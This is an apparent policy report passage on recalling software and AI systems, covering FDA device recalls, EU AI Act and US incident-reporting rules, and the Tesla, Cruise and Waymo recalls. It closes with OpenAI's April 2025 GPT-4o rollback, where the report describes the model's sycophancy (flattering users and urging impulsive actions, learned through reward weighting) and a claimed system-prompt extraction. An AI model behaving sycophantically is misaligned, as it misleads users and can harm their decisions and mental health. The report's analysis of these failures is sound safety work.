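The rest of the process depends on the hazard evaluation. The FDA said iRhythm had not carried out one that its own procedures required and had failed to report injuries and deaths within 30 days, RAPS (2023) reported. According to MassDevice, the agency alleged that iRhythm had known of complaints about the transmission limit since at least 2019, including two involving patients who died, but took formal corrective action only when the FDA inspected it. This does not prove that the limit caused the deaths. The alleged delay resembles the pattern Bae found among carmakers, whose delays lasted until the regulator opened an investigation.

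A recall by Philips is closer to the case of a hosted chatbot, because the faulty software ran as a central service. It processes heart recordings from wearable monitors and passes them to technicians, who decide what to report to the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, some recordings never reached the technicians because one analysis step was switched off. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, these included dangerous rhythms that an algorithm had already identified. The notice does not describe the software as AI. The agency had reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault, and put the recall in Class I.

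Philips sent its customers an urgent letter by certified mail on 18 December 2024, about five months after the last affected recordings. The recall's start date is uncertain, since MedTech Dive gives it as 20 November. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists 41,282 customers and a quantity of about 130,000, probably patients or prescriptions, but only one copy of the software. Philips would have to check on all 41,282 customers at level A, about 4,100 at level C and about 800 at level D.

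Correcting the one copy did not add the missed findings to patients' records. Each clinic had to log on to a website, read a list of its affected patients and choose whether Philips should reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of them. Philips then sent a report of what had changed. If the new analysis found an emergency, Philips included it in that report and did not send the usual alert. The company left it to doctors to contact patients, so a patient whose clinic ignored the letter might never have learned of the missed reading.

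The recall was still open in April 2026, 16 months after the letter. Philips (2025) called it "an advice update to clinicians" concerning "a limited number of patient prescriptions", which gives a very different impression of the danger than the FDA's classification does.

The case is also evidence that a company can recall a service. The FDA recorded a recall of a centrally run program even though no device was returned and the software on the patient's monitor was not updated. The staff member of the consumer product regulator whom Astvansh and colleagues cite thought a service could not be recalled. The FDA's recall rules exclude a product that never left the company's control, but only if the company has not released any of it for sale or use, so a hosted model that people already use would not qualify for the exclusion. The precedent does not extend to an ordinary chatbot, because the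 FDA's authority covers only products such as medical devices.

### How often companies recall AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Most of these events (109) involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 involved a delay or loss of function. The rest mainly involved physical or biochemical hazards.

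About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which generally does not require prospective testing on people. The early peak may partly reflect the age of the sample, since a device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by the end of the study. Estimates that allow for the different lengths of follow-up are less alarming, with 96.6% of devices getting through their first year without a recall and 91.8% getting through five years.

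Devices with no reported clinical validation had about 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those made by other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch early, but sales could also explain some of the difference. The study did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a fault is more likely to be found in a device used in thousands of hospitals than in a device used in ten.

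The finding about validation is less certain than that odds ratio suggests. Politecnico di Milano's *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Devices* (2026) describes a later study of 903 devices, which estimated a 39% higher rate of recall for devices with missing information about clinical studies than for those with published studies. The plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Missing evidence may well be a warning sign, but so few devices have been recalled that the difference in recall rates is hard to estimate.

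When the study by Lee and colleagues ended, 108 of the 182 events were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. "Unresolved" means that the FDA had not terminated the recall, so the figure cannot show how many faulty devices were still in use. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. The incident databases have the same gap for hosted AI, because they do not record repairs that companies make without announcing them.

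The causes of AI device recalls look more like those for other software-related devices than those for medical devices in general. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared 162 recalls of AI devices with recalls of other devices. Software design accounted for 42% of the AI recalls, compared with 32% for software-related devices and 7% for 510(k) devices in general. Companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls. The category "software design" is too broad to show how many of these recalls involved bad judgements by a trained model rather than an ordinary bug.

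### The EU AI Act

Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, a recall is any measure to get an AI system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a function that businesses already use is therefore a recall under the Act, though most people would call it a withdrawal. The Act's "deployers" do not include people who use AI for personal purposes, so the definition of recall fits a business customer better than someone chatting at home.

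Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. The article does not grade hazards or require the provider to tell the people whom the system judged, such as rejected job applicants.

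Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider must notify the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the cause. A provider that wants to roll back a model at once should therefore save the faulty version and its logs first.

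National authorities can act under Article 79 of the EU AI Act when a system presents a risk. If an authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, not only those in the country that complained.

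For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It can fine a provider that does not carry out the measures. A restriction could presumably be partial, which would suit a model that is safe on some surfaces and dangerous on others.

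These powers over general-purpose models, like Article 79, have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began a year earlier, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first group to December 2027 and the second to August 2028 at the latest. Under those dates, Article 20 would not yet bind anyone in December 2026, and Article 73 would have little to apply to. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so most chatbots would fall outside the high-risk duties on either timetable.

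### What a European recall notice may not contain

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products and is much more detailed about notices. Under Article 35, a company recalling a product must directly contact every affected customer it can identify, without undue delay. If it has a registration scheme or loyalty programme, it must use the contact details collected there. When it cannot reach everyone directly, it must publish a notice through the channels likely to reach the most people.

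Article 36 governs the recall notice, which must be headed "Product safety recall". The company must describe the product, with a picture, and the danger, tell people to stop using the product immediately, and explain the remedy and where to get help. It may not play down the risk with expressions such as "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary" or "in rare situations", or point out that nobody has reported an accident. The BEIS test of the word "voluntary" supports banning at least that word. Under Article 36, Philips's reference to "a limited number" of prescriptions would be hard to defend.

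It is unclear whether these rules cover a hosted chatbot. The regulation applies to "any item" supplied to consumers, including in the course of a service, and it lists a product's learning and predictive functions among the factors for judging safety. That would support including software. But the regulation defines a recall as getting back a product that consumers already have, and a consumer has nothing to return when a chatbot runs on the provider's servers. The rules more clearly cover a chatbot inside a talking toy, because the toy is plainly a product.

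A provider could follow the wording rules even where they may not apply to it, since plain wording takes little effort. The instruction to stop using the product immediately is less suitable. If the provider has already disabled the faulty function, the user may instead need to know which earlier answers to distrust.

### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have approached AI incidents by requiring reports to governments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that general-purpose AI providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

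| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the provider tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office, or a public safety agency in case of imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The relevant authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No |

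California allows more time than the EU code for a first report in ordinary cases, but less in an emergency. The EU code is more demanding after the first report. The provider must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' safety practices. These later reports should include the cause and the corrective action, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether service should resume.

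Both state laws are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. It also covers some smaller events, such as a death after the developer loses control of a model. A chatbot that gradually worsens many users' delusions may cause harm on a similar scale without any single incident that qualifies. Neither law gives its state a recall procedure like the FDA's. The order that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came under federal export controls instead.

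A provider may finish correcting a hosted model before the shortest of these deadlines. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it could roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this during the previous year. A report that arrives a day or more later can still help the authority investigate the cause and warn other providers, but it does little to protect the users who were talking to the model when it failed. The institute's review, with entries up to October 2025, found no framework for reporting serious incidents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI described internal response plans.

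### Grading a chatbot's behaviour

The FDA's questions about a hazard suit a misbehaving chatbot quite well. Suppose a new version of a model agrees with users too readily, even when they describe dangerous plans. The provider can ask whether it has already hurt anyone, how serious the harm could become, which users are most at risk (such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis), and whether users would notice the fault themselves. Most would not, because people seldom complain about being agreed with, so the provider has a stronger reason to tell them.

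The three classes are harder to apply to AI. Class I fits a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses, because a single answer could plausibly kill someone. The right class is less clear when a small risk is spread over a very large number of people. If 50 million people use a chatbot each week, and it pushes one in 500,000 of them towards serious self-harm, it harms 100 people a week. The probability is remote for any one user, which suggests Class II, but serious harm to someone is nearly certain, which suggests Class I. The FDA's definition can be read either way, so a provider that borrows the classes should also estimate the number of people harmed.

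The classes can include psychological harm as a health consequence when it amounts to illness or self-harm. But a slight increase in loneliness, or in confidence in a false belief, would probably fall into Class III or outside the scale, even if it affected millions of people. The provider may also be unable to tell which users the system affected, because some would have become lonelier anyway. A medical scale is a poor measure of harm to people who never used the product, such as someone whose photograph a model has altered into a sexual image.

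Scales made for AI may have similar gaps. Chinese guidelines for generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories come from a general standard for security incidents, so they suit a cyberattack or a tampered model better than a chatbot that flatters its users.

Recall depth is more useful for deciding who should be notified about a faulty AI system than for deciding where to correct it. The FDA's three levels of wholesalers, retailers and users roughly correspond to cloud resellers, deployers and the people who use the deployers' products. A provider that replaces a hosted model corrects it at all three levels at once, but still has to decide how far down to send the notice. Under the FDA's general rule, a notice about a serious hazard would go all the way to users. For a hosted model, it would make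 sense to also consider whether users still need to do anything after the replacement, as a clinic would if it had wrong doses in its files.

Effectiveness checks are useful for AI systems too, but in a different form. A provider can test a corrected model on its own servers by sending it questions on every surface, which is easier and more reliable than asking customers whether they have received a letter. It would have to contact deployers that keep their own copy or have stored faulty answers and ask what they have done. The provider could use the FDA's levels as a starting point, contacting every hospital or crisis service and a tenth of the businesses that use the model for low-risk work.

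The FDA sometimes delays publicizing a recall to avoid alarming patients before their doctors can explain the danger. People who have confided in a chatbot could also be distressed to learn from the news that its advice was harmful, but most of them have nobody in the doctor's role. Delay would leave the bad advice uncorrected, so it is probably better to message them directly, explaining the fault and offering a way to get help.

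The distinction between a completed and a terminated recall can, in principle, be applied easily to AI systems. A provider could announce that it has finished its correction, and someone independent could then decide whether the correction was adequate. In Europe, the Commission could make that decision when it has used its powers under Article 93. In the United States, no regulator is routinely responsible for closing a recall of an ordinary chatbot, so the provider usually decides both when the correction is finished and whether it is adequate.

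## Driving software: recalls carried out by remote update

For cars, unlike chatbots, NHTSA can judge whether a company's correction was adequate. If it doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall. It has opened queries into Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's robotaxi software, although each company had updated nearly every affected car with over-the-air (wireless) updates. A third company, Cruise, also corrected its software, but only after stopping its driverless service, which never reopened to the public.

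### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In more than two years of investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The alleged defect was in how the car supervised its driver. Tesla wrote in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

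Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars across every model Tesla had equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings in its defect notice, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA later listed in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

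| Problem | Change to the software |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that the automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
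| Drivers lose attention later in the trip | A one-week ban from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Autopilot stayed available while Tesla made these changes, and drivers could still use it on roads other than highways afterwards. Tesla could have limited Autopilot to highways but chose to check drivers' attention more strictly instead.

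The update spread much faster than an ordinary repair. Tesla's first quarterly report, for the start of 2024, listed 1,821,966 cars as remedied, or 90%. By the fifth report the share was 98.4%, compared with 62.1% at the same stage for the major manufacturers' recalls, and by the end of 2025 it was 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla did not deduct any cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, though the oldest dated from 2012, so the share of cars still on the road that had the update may have been higher.

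### An installed remedy and an effective one

NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, when about nine in ten cars already had the update. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, all of the same three types that had led to the recall. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path, in six it lost traction, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering.

The agency also tested cars at its research centre. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started. The first change in the table was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu to switch it on, and they could switch it off again while driving. Tesla therefore counted a car as remedied even if one of the five changes was inactive.

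A recall with a higher completion rate can prevent a smaller share of crashes, because the completion rate measures how many cars received the remedy, not how effective the remedy is at making the harm less frequent or less severe. Suppose one company repairs 62% of its cars with a part that prevents 90% of the crashes in question, while another updates 99% of its cars with software that prevents 20%. If all the cars were equally likely to crash, the first recall would prevent 0.62 × 0.9, or about 56%, of the crashes, and the second would prevent 0.99 × 0.2, or about 20%.

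The 20 crashes do not show that Tesla's remedy failed, because two million cars cover a great distance in four months and even a good remedy would leave some crashes. To judge the effect, NHTSA needed to know how many crashes to expect without the update. It asked Tesla for the miles that cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy, and for the number of attention warnings in each group. It also asked how many cars had the optional setting switched on and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

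Even those figures would need careful interpretation, because Tesla kept changing the software. It adjusted the new monitoring after releasing it, and sent out other updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and crashes in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left the other updates out of the recall. If crashes fell, either the remedy or one of those updates might be the cause. A car could also still count as repaired if Tesla later weakened part of the remedy.

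Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible and that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. The evidence that the recall did little is fairly good for the warnings, which NHTSA tested itself, and weaker for crashes. The query appears to still be open more than two and a half years later, with no published finding.

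### Cruise stops everything

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

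California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV withdrew only the riskiest use, and Cruise could still test cars in the state with a safety driver on board. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars in all its cities outside California, where the DMV had no authority. In November it stopped supervised driving as well.

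The DMV said that on the day after the crash Cruise had shown it video of only the first impact, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards officials.

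Cruise also filed crash reports that left out the dragging, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the omission. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

The software correction was quick by comparison. In early November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash that risked serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests would be very unlikely to reveal such a rare fault, so regulators would have had to rely heavily on Cruise's engineering and honesty.

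Cruise tried to return in stages. In April 2024 it put cars back on the road in Phoenix with people driving them, mainly to update its maps. The next month it let the software drive there with a safety driver ready to take over, then expanded to Texas. In the autumn it brought a few cars back to California, again with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before any driverless service for the public had resumed. The order of steps was sensible, but the attempt ended too early to show what evidence would have satisfied the DMV at the last one.

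It is hard to know whether a fuller account on the first day would have kept the service running, since the crash alone was serious enough to justify some restriction. But a regulator can limit a suspension to one function or place only if it trusts the company's description of the fault, and Cruise's incomplete account had given the DMV a reason to distrust the company.

### Waymo's school bus recall

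A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in cars run by Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had instructions to avoid blocking buses. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past it.

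Waymo set out the sequence in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own monitoring finds |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
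| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo decided to send out the fix 38 days after the first known case and finished installing it 18 days later. Meanwhile, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's filing doesn't make clear whether its engineers had found the cause by then.

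Waymo had installed the remedy on all the recalled cars two weeks before it decided that a recall was required, so the legal deadlines could not speed up the correction. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it sent no letters to owners. The filing mainly explained the fault to the public and gave NHTSA a remedy to check.

Waymo did not mention a rollback in the filing. Waymo said the fault appeared only with the August release, so returning to the previous version might have stopped it in October. But a rollback could also have brought back older faults, and Waymo may have judged a targeted fix safer.

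### The request to stop during school hours

Waymo kept its service running throughout. On 5 November, the day it began to install the fix, it wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations so far had occurred since that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 p.m. until the early evening.

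Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, so some or all of those five violations may have involved cars without it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Unlike the district, Waymo could have known which version each car was running, and its assurance on 5 November was at best premature.

NHTSA took up the request but did not order a halt. In an email of 24 November, the agency asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). It followed with a longer list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), covering how Waymo decides to ground its fleet or restrict where and when it operates, and when the remote staff who advise its cars may tell one to pass a school bus.

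Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

In its favour, the company reported in its filing that no collision had resulted from the fault and that the systems that detect pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus. Its safety board also considered how often human drivers break the same law. The Austin district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes in all, School Transportation News reported, so Waymo's 19 were probably around 0.3% of the total. That share would be alarming if Waymo's cars made up 0.1% of the traffic that meets school buses,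 but reassuring if they made up 1%. A halt would also have covered at least eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, and some passengers would presumably have switched to human drivers.

The argument for a restriction is that the danger came at known times and the worst possible outcome was the death of a child. A temporary halt would have been easy to reverse, and Waymo had not yet shown that the fix worked on the road. The case was strongest from 30 October to 17 November, when the company had diagnosed the fault but was still updating its cars. A restriction of only 18 days would have covered that period. After that, the decision depended on how far to trust a new fix, and the filing describes its validation only as "successful".

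Waymo might also have set a narrower limit, such as keeping its cars off known bus routes at pick-up times, or making any car that detected a school bus wait until the bus moved away. Avoiding only the streets around schools would have been less useful, because buses pick children up near their homes.

### After the update

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished its update, one of its empty cars came to a bus loading students in Austin. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport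 accidents, describes the sequence and mentions another incident two days later.

The fix may have worked as Waymo intended in this case. It stopped cars from driving on when their software judged that they were blocking a bus, but this car drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. The result was the same for the children at the bus stop, so the test of a remedy should count every illegal pass, whatever its cause.

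Education Week (2026) reported that the district repeated its request that month and said it was exploring legal action. On 23 January a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. NHTSA, which opened a separate investigation, said the child had run out from behind a parked car and suffered minor injuries. The crash gave some support for extra caution at school times, but it did not appear to involve a bus, so it is not evidence about the recall.

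On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

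"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents and their dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 10 incidents had occurred before the fix and 15 after, 60% would have come after it, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from about 5 to 1.3. That would be a large improvement, but well short of what Waymo implied when it told the school district that the updates were in place.

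Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. The claim is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation. If the violations did stop in March, the cause may have been a later change rather than the update that Waymo presented as the remedy.

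Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. When it found in 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had this interim update by 20 April, about two weeks before Waymo filed the recall. That summer it restricted freeway driving because, according to NHTSA, its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed. Waymo had no finished remedy in either case, whereas it kept the service running despite the school bus fault because it believed it had one.

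### Who decided, and on what evidence

| Company | Who chose the scope | What stopped | Evidence for continuing or returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Tesla, after talks with NHTSA | Autopilot for a week, for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings | No public test beforehand; NHTSA asked for crash and mileage data later |
| Cruise | The DMV in California, Cruise elsewhere | Driverless service, then all driving | Supervised driving in stages, which ended before a driverless return |
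| Waymo | Waymo, against the school district's request | Nothing during the school bus recall | Waymo's own validation and the lack of collisions |

The difference in scope follows legal powers more closely than harm. NHTSA had linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, yet Autopilot stayed in use, while Cruise lost its California service after one non-fatal crash. Cruise needed a state permit to run without a driver, and the DMV could suspend that permit immediately. Tesla needed no such permit because a human was legally driving. NHTSA can press for a recall, but that process is slow and centres on a remedy. Austin's school district had seen the violations first-hand but could only ask Waymo to stop or threaten to sue.

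The permit also put the burden of proof on Cruise, which had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return. Tesla and Waymo kept operating while NHTSA had to gather evidence that their remedies might be inadequate. In Waymo's case, this took almost a year to lead to a recall query. Most chatbot providers are in Tesla's position because they need no permit that a regulator could suspend.

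A chatbot provider could still collect the kind of data that NHTSA requested from Tesla. It could record how many conversations each version handled and how often the harmful behaviour occurred in that version, including cases with a cause other than the one it repaired. It would need to save the faulty version's figures before replacing that version, so that it could compare the new one with it.

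## GPT-4o: the rollback of April 2025 and the later removals

When an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI restored the version it had been running a few days earlier, rather than fixing the fault with new software as Waymo did with its school bus fault. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Four months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, but brought it back within days because users protested so strongly. Many people had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year, whereas the faulty update had been in use for less than a week.

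### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its second, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users.

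Recognising the fault was the slowest step and took about three days. Waymo's correction took 56 days from the first known case, partly because its engineers had to write a fix, whereas OpenAI already had a working version to return to.

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for comments on an outline and getting back words like "amazing" and "a game-changer". OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and the company acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health.

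OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that was the easiest correction. A system prompt is ordinary text that staff can rewrite without changing the model. Moving all of ChatGPT to another version could have caused new faults, and OpenAI says the move took a full day because it was keeping the service stable. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the correction. According to this account, the old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

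New instructions could restrain the model without changing its training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid only obvious flattery. The rollback removed the new training altogether, and OpenAI could do it without first understanding the cause. Four days after starting the rollback, OpenAI still called its diagnosis an "early assessment".

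### How approval from users can produce flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

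The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The model would then learn to flatter, even though neither signal's scores had changed.

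This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account does not describe any experiment that removed one change at a time. The company also saw cases where stored memories of a user made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs what it calls offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared material in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The update did well on these, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it specifically measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide, but a model that was too agreeable with well-meaning people could evidently pass.

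OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. The test counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the product, so it had much the same weakness as the training. A person who enjoys flattery gives a good rating that day, but if the flattery leads to a bad decision, the harm comes later and may never appear in OpenAI's figures.

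Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few testers' doubts against good results on every formal measure and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. A corrected update would have to meet these commitments, so they are the closest thing in this case to criteria for restoring service. OpenAI did not say what score would pass the sycophancy tests.

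### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little detail. A user who found ChatGPT oddly enthusiastic that weekend could not easily tell that the model had changed. Altman's public admission that it had become "too sycophantic and annoying" partly served the purpose of an interim notice in a car recall, but he did not advise users about the answers they had already received.

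In its first official explanation, OpenAI apologised for the flattery and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but gave no timeline or account of the testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he welcomed the second explanation, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI published this second explanation eight days after the release began, which is quick for such a detailed account, and included the embarrassing fact that it had overridden its testers' doubts.

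Neither explanation mentions contacting users individually or includes advice to reconsider what the model had told them. Willison told Goldman that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The rollback didn't help anyone who had already made such a decision. Someone who had left a job with ChatGPT's encouragement would have had to hear about the fault in the news and realize without help that it might have affected the advice.

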